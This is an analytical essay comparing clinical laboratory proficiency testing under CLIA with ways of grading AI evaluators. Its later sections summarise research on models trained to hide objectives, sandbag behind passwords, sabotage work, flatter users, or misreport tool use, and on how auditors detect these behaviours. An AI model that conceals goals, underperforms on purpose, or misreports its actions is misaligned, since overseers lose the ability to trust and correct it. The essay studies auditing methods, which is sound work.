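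Critics can fairly object that the categories depend more on how easy a test is to use than on how much harm a wrong result would do. LabCE's training page describes complexity as reflecting both, but none of the seven scorecard criteria refers to harm. The waiver rules include harm as only one of three alternative grounds, so a test can qualify by being simple and accurate, however serious an error would be. Home glucose meters are waived, even though a person with diabetes may use the reading to choose an insulin dose, and too much insulin can be fatal.

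The defence is that harm depends on the frequency of errors as well as their severity. If a test almost never gives a wrong result, the severity of an error matters less, and requiring a full laboratory could leave some patients untested, like Mahkorn's patient with strep throat. This is a reasonable argument for having a waived category, but it holds only if error rates stay low when a test moves from the manufacturer's study to a busy clinic, and CLIA provides no routine way to check whether they do.

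The invented bookkeeping evaluation would score as high complexity. It would get 3 points because deciding whether a reply conceals a mistake takes a lot of judgement, and another 3 because the evaluator has no established control material. Even with only 2 each for knowledge, training, preparation and troubleshooting, and 1 for running the tasks automatically, the total is 15. As an in-house test, it would count as high complexity whatever its score. But the scorecard measures how hard a test is to run. If the evaluator packaged its 200 tasks with an automatic grader, so that anybody could get a percentage by pressing a button, the score could fall to 9, which is moderate complexity, as for the glucose analyser. Nobody would know the model's true rate of hiding mistakes any more accurately than before.

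## How is a proficiency test graded when nobody knows the true value?

The organisations that run proficiency tests often don't know the true values of their samples. Belk and Sunderman could calculate theirs, but today's providers mostly send out serum, plasma or whole blood, and someone has to measure the glucose in it with a method that has its own errors. For most analytes, providers therefore grade each laboratory against the average of other laboratories with similar equipment.

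### One round

CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a brochure for laboratories, says that a typing mistake in any of the five results in a round counts as a wrong answer and that late results score zero. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* allows leniency for a missed round only if the laboratory had stopped testing patients at the time, gave notice before the deadline and took part in the previous two rounds.

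The provider marks a numerical result as correct if it lies within the *acceptance limit*, a margin above and below the assigned value. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) tightened many of these limits from 11 July 2024. The margin for albumin, a blood protein, was 10%, according to CDC's *Currently Regulated Analytes and Their Criteria for Acceptable Performance*, and is now 8%. The margin for glucose went from 10% to 8%, or 6 mg/dL if that is greater. The 6 mg/dL margin applies to samples below 75 mg/dL, where 8% could be stricter than instruments can meet or doctors need.

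Here is an invented round for glucose.

| Sample | Assigned value (mg/dL) | Acceptable range | Laboratory's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 44–56 | 55 | Correct |
| 2 | 90 | 82.8–97.2 | 93 | Correct |
| 3 | 126 | 115.9–136.1 | 138 | Wrong |
| 4 | 200 | 184–216 | 209 | Correct |
| 5 | 300 | 276–324 | 315 | Correct |

The laboratory scores 80%, which is the pass mark for most analytes. Under the old limit it would have scored 100%, because the range for sample 3 went up to 138.6. All five results are 3% to 10% too high, so the instrument probably needs recalibrating, but the score doesn't show that. In its brochure, CMS tells laboratories to investigate a single miss even when they pass.

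Blood banks have a stricter pass mark, because a transfusion of the wrong blood group can kill. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; ABO group and D (Rho) typing* (2012) already required 100% for blood grouping, and the 2022 rule raised the mark for detecting unexpected antibodies from 80% to 100%. People who read Pap smears take a separate examination with a pass mark of 90%.

Under the rules, a failed round is *unsatisfactory* performance, and two failures in three rounds are *unsuccessful* performance, which leads to a citation. If CMS orders a laboratory to stop testing for an analyte, the laboratory must find and correct the cause and pass two rounds in a row before it can start again.

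### What five samples can show

Suppose a laboratory gets each sample right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of one another. It passes a round if it gets all five right or exactly four, so its chance of passing is

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*).

For a laboratory that is right 80% of the time, the chance of passing a round is 0.328 + 0.410, or about 74%. Its chance of failing a round, *q*, is therefore about 26%, and its chance of failing at least two rounds out of three is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, or about 17%.

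| Share of samples the laboratory gets right | Chance of passing a round | Chance of failing at least two rounds in three |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.6% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 92% | 2% |
| 80% | 74% | 17% |
| 70% | 53% | 46% |
| 50% | 19% | 91% |

A laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong therefore has an 83% chance of avoiding a citation over a year's three rounds. Over two years, its chance of a citation is only 37%. If CMS stops it from testing and it does not improve, it has a 54% chance of passing the two rounds it needs to resume testing. But the scheme hardly ever penalises a good laboratory. A laboratory that is right 98% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of failing two rounds in three.

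Errors in real laboratories are often not independent, which can help the scheme detect them. If a laboratory's glucose results run 12% too high, with random variation of about 2%, it will miss nearly every sample above 75 mg/dL and fail almost every round. If they run 4% too high, it will rarely miss one. Five samples are good at revealing a large, steady error, such as a bad calibration, but not occasional blunders, such as swapping two tubes.

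More frequent rounds would catch bad laboratories sooner. It now takes about eight months to identify a laboratory as unsuccessful. CMS considered changing the number of rounds, but found that adding rounds would raise costs and that cutting them to two a year would increase the time to at least twelve months.

The acceptance limits also affect how much a pass means. CMS started from biological variation, which is how much an analyte naturally differs between people and within one person over time. If an analyte varies little, a small change can matter, so laboratories need to measure it more accurately. Trials comparing patients' outcomes at different levels of accuracy would have been the ideal basis, but they are seldom possible. CMS then had providers regrade two years of old results under several possible limits, and aimed for limits at which 1% to 2% of laboratories would miss each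 sample. For 19 of the 53 analytes with data on biological variation, it chose a looser limit than the one based on that data, because current methods could not meet the stricter one.

So the limits depend partly on how many laboratories would fail. Commenters asked for a 12% limit on directly measured LDL cholesterol, which is the National Cholesterol Education Program's accuracy target, but CMS kept 20% after running the simulations again. CMS says the limits are for finding laboratories that do much worse than the rest, and its choice makes sense for that purpose. It warns laboratories not to use the limits as accuracy goals. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory's results are accurate enough to guide treatment.

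A margin like the one for glucose would be far too narrow for the invented bookkeeping evaluation. Suppose the model's true rate of hiding mistakes is 7%. A margin of 8% of that rate either way runs from 6.44% to 7.56%. With 200 tasks, an evaluator would have to count 13, 14 or 15 cases to pass, and even a flawless evaluator would do that only about a third of the time, because the model's behavior on each task varies by chance. A flawless evaluator would need about 8,000 tasks to pass 95% of the time. Glucose tests don't have this problem because a drop of serum contains an enormous number of glucose molecules.

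### Where the assigned value comes from

The best source for the assigned value is a *reference method*, a slower and more exact procedure that a specialised laboratory runs on the sample. According to CDC scientists writing in MLO, the plan under CLIA was to set assigned values through a national system of reference methods. That proved impossible, and providers seldom use reference methods for this purpose.

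Providers can also grade against the average of all participants' results. They first discard any result more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the original average, so that one misplaced decimal point doesn't distort the final average. This works well when different methods agree.

When methods disagree, providers usually grade each laboratory against the average of its *peer group*, the laboratories that use similar instruments, methods or reagents. One sample may have a dozen or more peer groups, each with its own assigned value. If a group has fewer than ten members, the provider normally uses the average of all participants instead.

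Yes-or-no results, such as those from an HIV test, can't be averaged, so providers use the answer that enough laboratories agree on. At least 80% of participants must give that answer, or at least 80% of a group of ten or more expert laboratories, which the rules call referee laboratories. Blood grouping requires agreement from 95% of participants or all the referees.

Many proficiency-testing schemes don't use fixed margins, and grade numerical results with a *z-score*:

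*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *s*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and *s* is the standard deviation the scheme has chosen for grading. By common convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one below −3 or above 3 is not. If the assigned value is 126 and the laboratory reports 138, its z-score is 2 when *s* is 6, and 4 when *s* is 3. So if *s* comes from the peer group's results, the same error can pass in a group whose results vary widely and fail in a more precise one. This is one reason CMS prefers fixed margins. Under CLIA, only the count of different types of white blood cell still has a limit expressed in standard deviations.

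A provider can grade a sample for a numerical analyte against the participants' or the referees' results only if at least 80% of those results fall within the acceptance limit. It must try both groups, and if neither reaches 80%, every laboratory gets credit for the sample. The sample still counts as one of the five, so a laboratory that is right 80% of the time then has an 82% chance of passing the round. If a whole round goes ungraded, every laboratory gets what CMS's brochure calls an artificial score of 100% and has to check its accuracy in some other way.

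Laboratories thus get full marks on the samples they disagree about most. Tighter limits can make this more common, because fewer results fall inside them. When CMS proposed cutting the fixed margin for lead in blood from 4 to 2 micrograms per decilitre, one commenter warned that more samples would go ungraded. CMS still adopted the change, because small amounts of lead harm children and it expected laboratories and manufacturers to move to better methods.

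### Why test samples behave differently

Providers need peer groups partly because their samples are not quite like patients' blood. Each sample must be made in large enough quantities for thousands of laboratories and stay stable in the post, so providers may freeze-dry it or add preservatives. They may also add a concentrated enzyme to imitate a sick patient's blood. Everything in a sample apart from the analyte is its *matrix*, and a *matrix effect* is the change that the matrix causes in a result. If a matrix effect changes one method's results more than another's, the sample lacks *commutability*, meaning that the methods do not respond to it as they do to patient samples.

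Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, describes how New York State's proficiency-testing programme tested this. In one round, the programme sent its laboratories ordinary liquid human serum, liquid serum made from plasma, and freeze-dried serum made from plasma. The clearest difference was in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged muscle. With the ordinary liquid serum, the results formed a single normal distribution with an average of 149 units per litre and a standard deviation of 11.2% of the average. With the freeze-dried serum, laboratories using the same methods produced two apparent clusters. The average was 122 units per litre, and the standard deviation was 33.1% of the average.

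The table gives the standard deviation between laboratories, as a percentage of the average, for several analytes.

| Analyte | Liquid serum | Freeze-dried serum |
|---|---|---|
| Creatine kinase | 11.2% | 33.1% |
| HDL cholesterol | 11.4% | 52.1% |
| Creatinine (a measure of kidney function) | 10.4% | 44.9% |
| Calcium | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Glucose | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Sodium | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Drying the serum had affected some analytes much more than others. Rej concluded that laboratories adding the wrong amount of water to the dried powder was not the main cause of the extra variation. Such errors would have made the glucose and sodium results vary more too, and they didn't.

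The two clusters make creatine kinase very hard to grade with a single assigned value. The average of 122 may fall in the gap between them, where few laboratories' results lie. The current limit for creatine kinase is 20%, and about 93% of results would be within that limit if they followed a bell curve as narrow as the one for liquid serum. For the freeze-dried results, the share would almost certainly be below the required 80%, so the provider could grade them only by splitting the laboratories into groups.

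Test samples can also be too clean if they lack the drugs and drug breakdown products found in patients' blood, some of which interfere with particular methods. Rej calls this absence a "reverse matrix effect". A laboratory can do well on such samples and still report wrong results for patients who take an interfering drug.

### When both groups pass

Suppose that half of the laboratories in a glucose survey use instrument A and half use instrument B. On one sample, the A laboratories average 115 mg/dL and the B laboratories average 138, which is 20% higher. (Real glucose methods agree much better than this.) With peer-group grading, A laboratories pass if they report between 105.8 and 124.2, and B laboratories pass between 127.0 and 149.0. A typical laboratory in either group passes, although the two ranges don't overlap.

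The gap has two possible explanations, and the survey's results would look the same under either. The sample may lack commutability, in which case both instruments might give the same patient a reading of 126, and peer grading has correctly kept a fault in the sample from affecting the grades. Or one manufacturer may have calibrated its instrument badly, in which case a patient whose fasting blood reads 115 at one hospital will get 138 at the next, and only the second hospital will suspect diabetes.

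Using one average for everybody would not solve this. The overall average is 126.5, which makes the acceptable range 116.4 to 136.6, and the average laboratory in each group falls outside that range. Well under 80% of the results would be acceptable, so unless its referees agreed on an answer, the provider could not grade the sample and every laboratory would get credit.

The argument for peer grading is that it is fair to laboratories and still finds many errors. A laboratory cannot control how the provider prepared the sample, but if its result differs from those of hundreds of others using the same instrument, it has probably made an error. According to MLO, samples that lack commutability can still work well for comparing laboratories within a peer group.

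Rej objected that peer grading can keep clinically unacceptable methods in use. He also complained that the criteria for forming the groups were vague, and wanted providers to disclose how they set each assigned value. At the time, the rules allowed peer grading only if no reference method was available or if the provider had shown scientifically that a method's error on test samples did not occur with patients' specimens. Providers typically skipped the proof because it was slow and expensive. CMS dropped that requirement in its 2022 rule because enforcing it would have meant testing every new batch of samples on the analysers of several peer groups, which CMS considered unworkable. The concern about cost is reasonable, but without the requirement nobody has a duty to find out whether a method's error on test samples also occurs with patients' specimens.

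CMS's 2022 rule bars providers from basing peer groups on reagent *lots*, or production batches, because a manufacturer sometimes ships a faulty lot. If a provider compared the laboratories using that lot only with one another, the laboratories could all be wrong by the same amount and all pass.

AI evaluators could use peer grading without knowing any model's true disposition. Suppose twenty evaluators give the bookkeeping assistant short written tasks and find that it hides mistakes 7% of the time on average, while another twenty put it through long simulated jobs and find 21%. Peer grading would flag an evaluator in the first group that reported 15%, which probably misapplied the shared scoring rules. But it would pass both an evaluator in the first group that reported 7% and one in the second that reported 21%, even though one rate is three times the other.

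CLIA exempts procedures from proficiency testing when the government decides that a test "cannot reasonably be developed". When CMS chose which analytes to add to the testing requirements in 2022, it left out vitamin D because methods for measuring it were not standardised enough.

### Accuracy-based surveys

The best way to fix the problem with peer grading is to send laboratories unmodified material from patients or donors. Without matrix effects, every method should give the same result, so the provider can grade everyone against one assigned value, ideally from a reference method. A badly calibrated instrument then fails, however many laboratories use it. CAP calls surveys that use this material *accuracy-based*. Its president at the time, Williams (2019), counted ten of them, including a new one that covered glucose, while CAP had offered 650 surveys of all kinds the year before.

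There are so few partly because real blood is hard to get in bulk. If 5,000 laboratories each need one millilitre of serum, the provider needs five litres of serum for each sample, which takes about ten litres of blood. Some of the blood should have abnormal levels of the analyte, and all of it must stay fresh until the laboratories test it.

The two kinds of sample led to a dispute over haemoglobin A1c, a blood test for diabetes that reflects average glucose over about three months. The 2022 rule made proficiency testing compulsory for it. CMS had first proposed a limit of 10%, but many commenters wanted 6% and several wanted 5%. They feared that a loose federal limit would undo years of work with manufacturers to make the test more accurate. One provider suggested 6% for commutable samples and 10% for the others.

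In CMS's first simulations, laboratories did worse on samples that lacked commutability, especially with limits below 10%. CMS could not tell whether this was because of the samples or because those laboratories used different methods. It was reluctant to fail laboratories over errors that might not affect patients, since doing so might reduce access to an important test. It also pointed out that accreditors could set a stricter limit for the laboratories they accredit, and that one accuracy-based programme had already gradually tightened its limit without a federal requirement.

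Newer simulations showed better results, and CMS settled on 8% for both kinds of sample. The usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes is a haemoglobin A1c of 6.5%. A laboratory that reports 6.0% for a sample with that value passes under the 8% limit but would have failed under the 6% limit that many commenters wanted.

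## Could an AI model serve as a reference sample?

To grade AI evaluators as CLIA grades laboratories, a provider would need models with assigned values that it could defend. For the bookkeeping assistant, the provider would have to know whether the model hides its mistakes, and ideally how often. It could establish this by building the behaviour into a model itself, using a released model whose misconduct was later discovered, or accepting the answer most evaluators agree on.

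### Planting the behaviour

Belk and Sunderman could grade their laboratories because somebody had weighed the chemicals that went into each solution. A developer can do something similar by training a model to have a particular hidden tendency, which makes it a *planted-behaviour model*. (Researchers usually call it a "model organism".)

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams of auditors such a model, trained to exploit about fifty supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models are automated graders that score a language model's answers during training, and one supposed flaw was that they gave higher scores to answers that recommend films. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and provides a rebuilt version of the model for others to use. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri,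 Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Because all four teams had the same model, the experiment could not show how often they would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

*AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess when asked. Another AI model, acting as an automated investigator, questioned each one and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which gave the model being tested many varied pieces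 of text to continue.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a much larger collection of 720 small models. Each model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule that depends on one to four of the ten facts in the question. The researchers know each model's exact rule and kept only models that followed it more than 95% of the time, so the assigned values are excellent. But a rule for buying cars has little in common with a tendency to deceive, and the researchers acknowledge that they gave up some realism for control.

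Planting a disposition gives the provider a good yes-or-no answer about whether the model has it, but not a rate. The builders know what they trained the model to do, but they have to measure how often it does so, with tests much like an evaluator's. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had another AI model score the replies. A provider could therefore grade an evaluator on whether it noticed that the bookkeeping assistant hides mistakes, but grading the evaluator's rate of 7% against the provider's own 10% would only compare the results of two tests of the same kind.

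### Are planted tendencies as hard to find as natural ones?

A reference sample should also be commutable, which Rej's freeze-dried serum was not for creatine kinase. For AI models, commutability means that an evaluator who is good at finding planted deception should be about as good at finding deception that arose by accident in ordinary training.

Some evidence suggests that planted tendencies are too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with planted behaviours. It compares each model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) before and after the planting. The differences contained readable traces of the planted behaviour, and the paper calls these traces "artificially strong" compared with what realistic training would leave.

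Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in small models. One was mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They planted each habit with seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. An automated investigator then tried to identify the habit, using a tool that describes a model's activations in plain language. It succeeded about 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% of the time with the most realistic method, which planted the habit during a rerun of ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

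Planting can also make a tendency harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that it can damage a model's general abilities. Some of the *Pando* models had learned to answer only yes or no, and one of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a less damaging method. Where general ability recovered most, the planted rule became easier to read with one of the tools for inspecting activations. In a separate set of medical models, the effect varied with the planted behaviour. Models with better medical knowledge revealed more of a planted racial bias, while models with better conversation revealed less of a planted gender bias.

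Even two models with the same planted objective can differ in how hard it is to uncover. Marks and colleagues prompted their model in two unusual ways, which revealed information about its objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Both techniques essentially failed on the copy that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51% for models whose training made them easiest to audit and 22% for those whose training made them hardest.

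A provider therefore cannot assume that planted models are too easy by some fixed amount and raise the pass mark to compensate. As with serum, the error also depends on the evaluator's method. An evaluator who inspects the activations may do far better in the round than on a real product because of traces there, but those traces don't help an evaluator who can only talk to the model.

Skill with models that have planted behaviours carries over to some extent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic also used the agent on Claude Opus 4 before release, and it found several real oddities that the company described in its published safety report, but nobody knows what it missed. To test commutability properly, researchers would have to run many methods on both planted and natural tendencies.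 They would also need the right answers for the natural ones, which they don't have.

### The clean control

A fair round also needs models without the behaviour, or an evaluator could pass by reporting it in every model. A chemist can make a sample with no glucose in it, but it is much harder to make a model that certainly has no tendency to deceive.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately score below their ability. One team, based mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a second team tried to tell them apart. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly and had given each benign model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging. After another 80 hours, now with permission to retrain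 the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The sandbagging models were easy to certify because each had a password that restored its full performance. Each had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. No password could prove that a benign model wasn't holding back, so Taylor and colleagues required each benign model to score no more than five points below the model it came from, and a referee reviewed how it had been made. Training had lowered two benign models' scores on one set of hacking challenges by about ten points. Taylor and colleagues left those two models out of that test because they could not rule out that the models had learned to underperform.

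*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem with controls, which is that the benign models also misbehaved. The study used three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and two benign versions. A human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours by reading conversations that an automated agent had produced, though the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. However, the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and one of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. In a graded round that counted this model as benign, an evaluator who correctly called it deceptive would lose a point.

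The provider can reduce this problem by asking whether a model shows one named behaviour more often than its parent model does, rather than whether it is deceptive. It can then measure both models before the round. But naming the behaviour reveals much of the answer. When Anthropic described a behaviour to an automated agent, the agent built tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A different agent, which had to find the hidden objective in the Marks model without such a description, succeeded 13% of the time, or 42% when many copies pooled their findings. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but an evaluator who can confirm a suspected behaviour may still miss a problem that nobody has named.

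### A round of eight models

Suppose a provider sends every evaluator eight versions of the bookkeeping assistant. Four have a planted tendency to hide mistakes and four do not. The evaluator must say whether each version has the tendency, and needs at least seven correct answers to pass.

There are 256 possible sets of answers, of which one has all eight right and eight have exactly seven right. An evaluator who guesses therefore passes 9 times in 256, or about 3.5% of the time. One who is right on 80% of models passes with probability

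0.8⁸ + 8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 = 0.168 + 0.336,

or about 50%. (The provider should not reveal that there are four of each. An evaluator who knew would always name four, so every false accusation would come with a missed model, and a score of exactly seven would be impossible.)

If the provider lowers the pass mark to six, the evaluator with 80% accuracy passes 80% of the time, but one guesser in seven also passes. A round with more samples separates the two better.

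| Share of models the evaluator gets right | 8 models, 7 needed | 24 models, 17 needed | 40 models, 36 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3.5% | 3.2% | Almost never |
| 80% | 50% | 91% | 8% |
| 90% | 81% | 99.8% | 63% |
| 95% | 94% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If being right 80% of the time is good enough, the provider can separate competent evaluators from guessers with 24 models. If the public needs evaluators who are right 95% of the time, the provider needs about 40 models to exclude most of those who are right only 80% of the time.

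The time needed to audit the models depends on how well they hide their behaviour. Taylor and colleagues' second team spent 48 person-hours per model. At that rate, eight models take 384 hours, 24 take 1,152, and 40 take 1,920, which is about a year's work for one person. The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment needed only 24 minutes per model, or two working days for 40 models, but those models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. The provider also has to build the models. For each behaviour in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 6,000 training conversations for one method and 40,000 documents for the other.

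These calculations assume that an evaluator's errors are independent. If the provider plants all four tendencies in the same way, an evaluator whose tools fail on that kind of training may miss all four, and the round then gives little more information than a test on one model would. The provider should therefore vary the training methods.

Reference models also quickly become less useful as tests once participants have seen them. A laboratory gains nothing from knowing last round's glucose values, because the next round has new serum. A provider can reuse a model, but Anthropic points out that human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Automated agents can start afresh each time, though their developers may have tuned them to a familiar model. Anthropic says it developed and tested its investigator on the same planted-behaviour model, so the 13% and 42% may overstate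 the investigator's performance. *AuditBench* and *Pando* are public, which makes them useful for practice but unsuitable for a graded round.

A provider would therefore need new models for each round. It would also need to change how it planted the behaviours, because participants would learn to recognise the traces of a reused method. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this by giving some benign models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, so that the other team could not win just by spotting that a model had been retrained.

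### Models whose misconduct came out later

A released model with a real fault avoids the problem of commutability, because the fault arose in ordinary development. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one, an updated version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model released in April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

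A provider could disguise that version and mix it with earlier ones. But the case is famous, so an evaluator who recognised the model would know the answer. OpenAI would also have to keep the withdrawn version available. The company described it as "noticeably more sycophantic", which is enough for a yes-or-no question but doesn't give a rate.

Later OpenAI models do have measured rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but tells the user that it searched the web (The Decoder, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*). It occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies.

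These figures would allow a different kind of round, in which evaluators forecast a model's rates before its release and the provider grades the forecasts against what the model did afterward. Nobody could leak the answers, because they would not exist when the evaluators made their forecasts.

Williams and colleagues made such forecasts by having the new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older one. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Their estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the estimate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Acceptance limits for such forecasts would have to be far wider than the 8% allowed for glucose.

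The assigned values also have a weakness, because the same AI graders labelled both the forecasts and the real conversations. If the graders miss some kind of deception, they will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. An outside evaluator with a better grader would find more deception than the assigned value allows and could fail as a result. People could check a random sample of the conversations by hand, but they might also miss a well-concealed lie.

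Outside evaluators also lack access to private conversations. OpenAI tested a substitute by having five of its models write new final replies in about 100,000 public conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from public data were weaker but still informative. The developer would still have to supply the assigned values, which are the answers used to grade the evaluators of its own products.

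### What agreement would reward

Consensus is the easiest way to get an assigned value. CLIA's 80% agreement rule for yes-or-no results works if most laboratories are right, but *AuditBench* gives reason to doubt that most AI evaluators would be right about a well-hidden disposition.

Suppose ten evaluators work independently, and each has a 22% chance of finding a planted behaviour, the average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*. The chance that at least eight of them report the model as clean is about 62%, while the right answer would almost never reach 80% agreement. If eight or more did report the model as clean, "clean" would become the assigned value, and anyone who had found the behaviour would lose a point.

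This problem is worse when evaluators share methods. If all ten use the same tool and it misses the behaviour, they will all agree on the wrong answer. If nine use it and the tenth uses a better tool that finds the behaviour, only the tenth will fail. Consensus grading would therefore reward evaluators for using the same tools as everyone else and mark them down for each behaviour they found that the others missed.

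Something similar happened at OpenAI before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI says that its automated tests generally looked good and that a small trial with users went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, so their agreement was poor evidence that the model was not sycophantic. If the majority had set the assigned value, the testers who felt something was off would have been marked wrong.

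A provider could instead rely on expert referees, as CLIA allows. For AI models, these could be evaluators with deeper access than the participants. Anthropic found that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were key to finding the hidden objective in the Marks model. But that model's training data included documents that explicitly described the supposed flaws it would exploit. If a tendency arose by accident, the referees would probably find no such documents.

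## Do laboratories treat test samples like patient samples?

Even with accurate assigned values, a proficiency test shows how a laboratory handles patient samples only if the laboratory handles the test samples the same way. To ensure this, CLIA requires laboratories to put test samples through their ordinary routine. According to the CMS brochure, this includes having the usual staff analyse them alongside patient samples. CLIA also forbids laboratories to send test samples to another laboratory for any reason, or to discuss results with one before the deadline. A laboratory that receives another laboratory's test samples must not test them and must report the sender.

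The two rules can conflict, because ordinary handling sometimes includes sending a specimen away. For example, when a patient's blood tests positive for Lyme disease, many laboratories send it to a specialist laboratory to confirm the result. With a test sample, they must stop after the first test and tick "would refer" on the form.

### The penalty for sending a sample away

CLIA originally required CMS to revoke a laboratory's certificate for at least a year if the laboratory intentionally referred a test sample to another. It also barred the owner and operator from owning or running any laboratory for two years. According to the House debate in the Congressional Record's *Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act of 2012* (2012), these penalties had become a problem because hospitals had merged into large systems, so a mistake in one laboratory could close every laboratory with the same owner.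 CMS maintained that the law required the penalties even when the referral was accidental. A hospital without a certificate could either close its emergency department and operating rooms or pay millions of dollars for an outside laboratory to take over.

The best-known case was at Ohio State University's medical centre, whose main laboratory ran 7.24 million tests in 2011. According to G2 Intelligence's *Ohio State Lab Settles CLIA PT Referral Case* (2015), the laboratory sent a Lyme disease test sample to the Mayo Clinic for confirmation in February 2012. A review then found that it had also sent five blood-culture samples to another Ohio State laboratory, which had a separate certificate. The centre reported all six referrals itself and said they were accidental. CMS still ordered the main laboratory's certificate revoked, effective that August. The centre appealed, which put the order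 on hold, and later settled by agreeing to pay $268,000, appoint a new laboratory director and give staff more training.

The Dark Report's *Time for Congress to Properly Fix CLIA PT Issue* (2012), an editorial in a trade newsletter, took up the case, and Congress changed the law before the end of the year. U.S. Congress' *Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act of 2012* (2012), usually called the TEST Act, changed "shall" to "may" in the clause on revocation and let the government replace the two-year ban with lesser penalties. It also settled the conflict between the two rules by stating that the duty to treat test samples like patients' specimens never permits a referral.

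In 2014 CMS divided proficiency testing referrals into three categories. According to HHS's *Proficiency Testing (PT) Referral Categories*, CMS revokes certificates only for the most serious violations. G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban* explains that these are second offences and cases in which a laboratory reports another's results as its own. The laboratory then loses its certificate for at least a year, and its owner or operator is banned for at least as long. If a laboratory reports its own results but has already seen another's, CMS suspends or limits its certificate for less than a year. Other referrals lead to fines and compulsory retraining. CAP Today's *PT referral rules bring regulatory relief for labs* describes a second rule from the same month, which added a one-time exception for some referrals.

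The old penalties probably did little to deter cheating. A laboratory that copies another's answers has a strong reason to hide it, while one that makes an honest mistake may report it. Michael Grimm, a sponsor of the TEST Act, complained that the law treated both kinds of laboratory the same way.

### What the inspectors suspected

Laboratories can also improve their scores in less blatant ways than sending samples away. In the study that preceded CLIA, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that almost 90% of the state survey staff it interviewed believed laboratories gave test samples special handling. One surveyor said, "Common sense tells us that a laboratory will put its best foot forward." A laboratory might give the sample to its best analyst, spend longer on it, run it several times or ask colleagues elsewhere what they had found.

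Only 27 states had any evidence of laboratories sending their test samples to other laboratories, and HCFA had not removed any laboratory for it in three years. Surveyors sometimes found the evidence almost by accident. Some laboratories returned results that required equipment they didn't own, and others enclosed paperwork showing that an outside laboratory had done the work. In one case, an inspector found billing records for a sample the laboratory had sent out, but they were gone by the follow-up visit.

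Under CLIA, laboratories must now sign a statement that they handled the test samples like patient samples. Violations are still hard to prove. An HHS appeals decision describes a 1999 case in which CMS accused a laboratory of either sending its test samples to another laboratory or working on them with one. The laboratory replied that CMS had misunderstood how it dated its worksheets.

CAP agreed with the Inspector General that laboratories handled test samples differently from patient samples, but argued that this did not matter for regulation. In its experience, special handling did not turn an unacceptable laboratory into an acceptable one.

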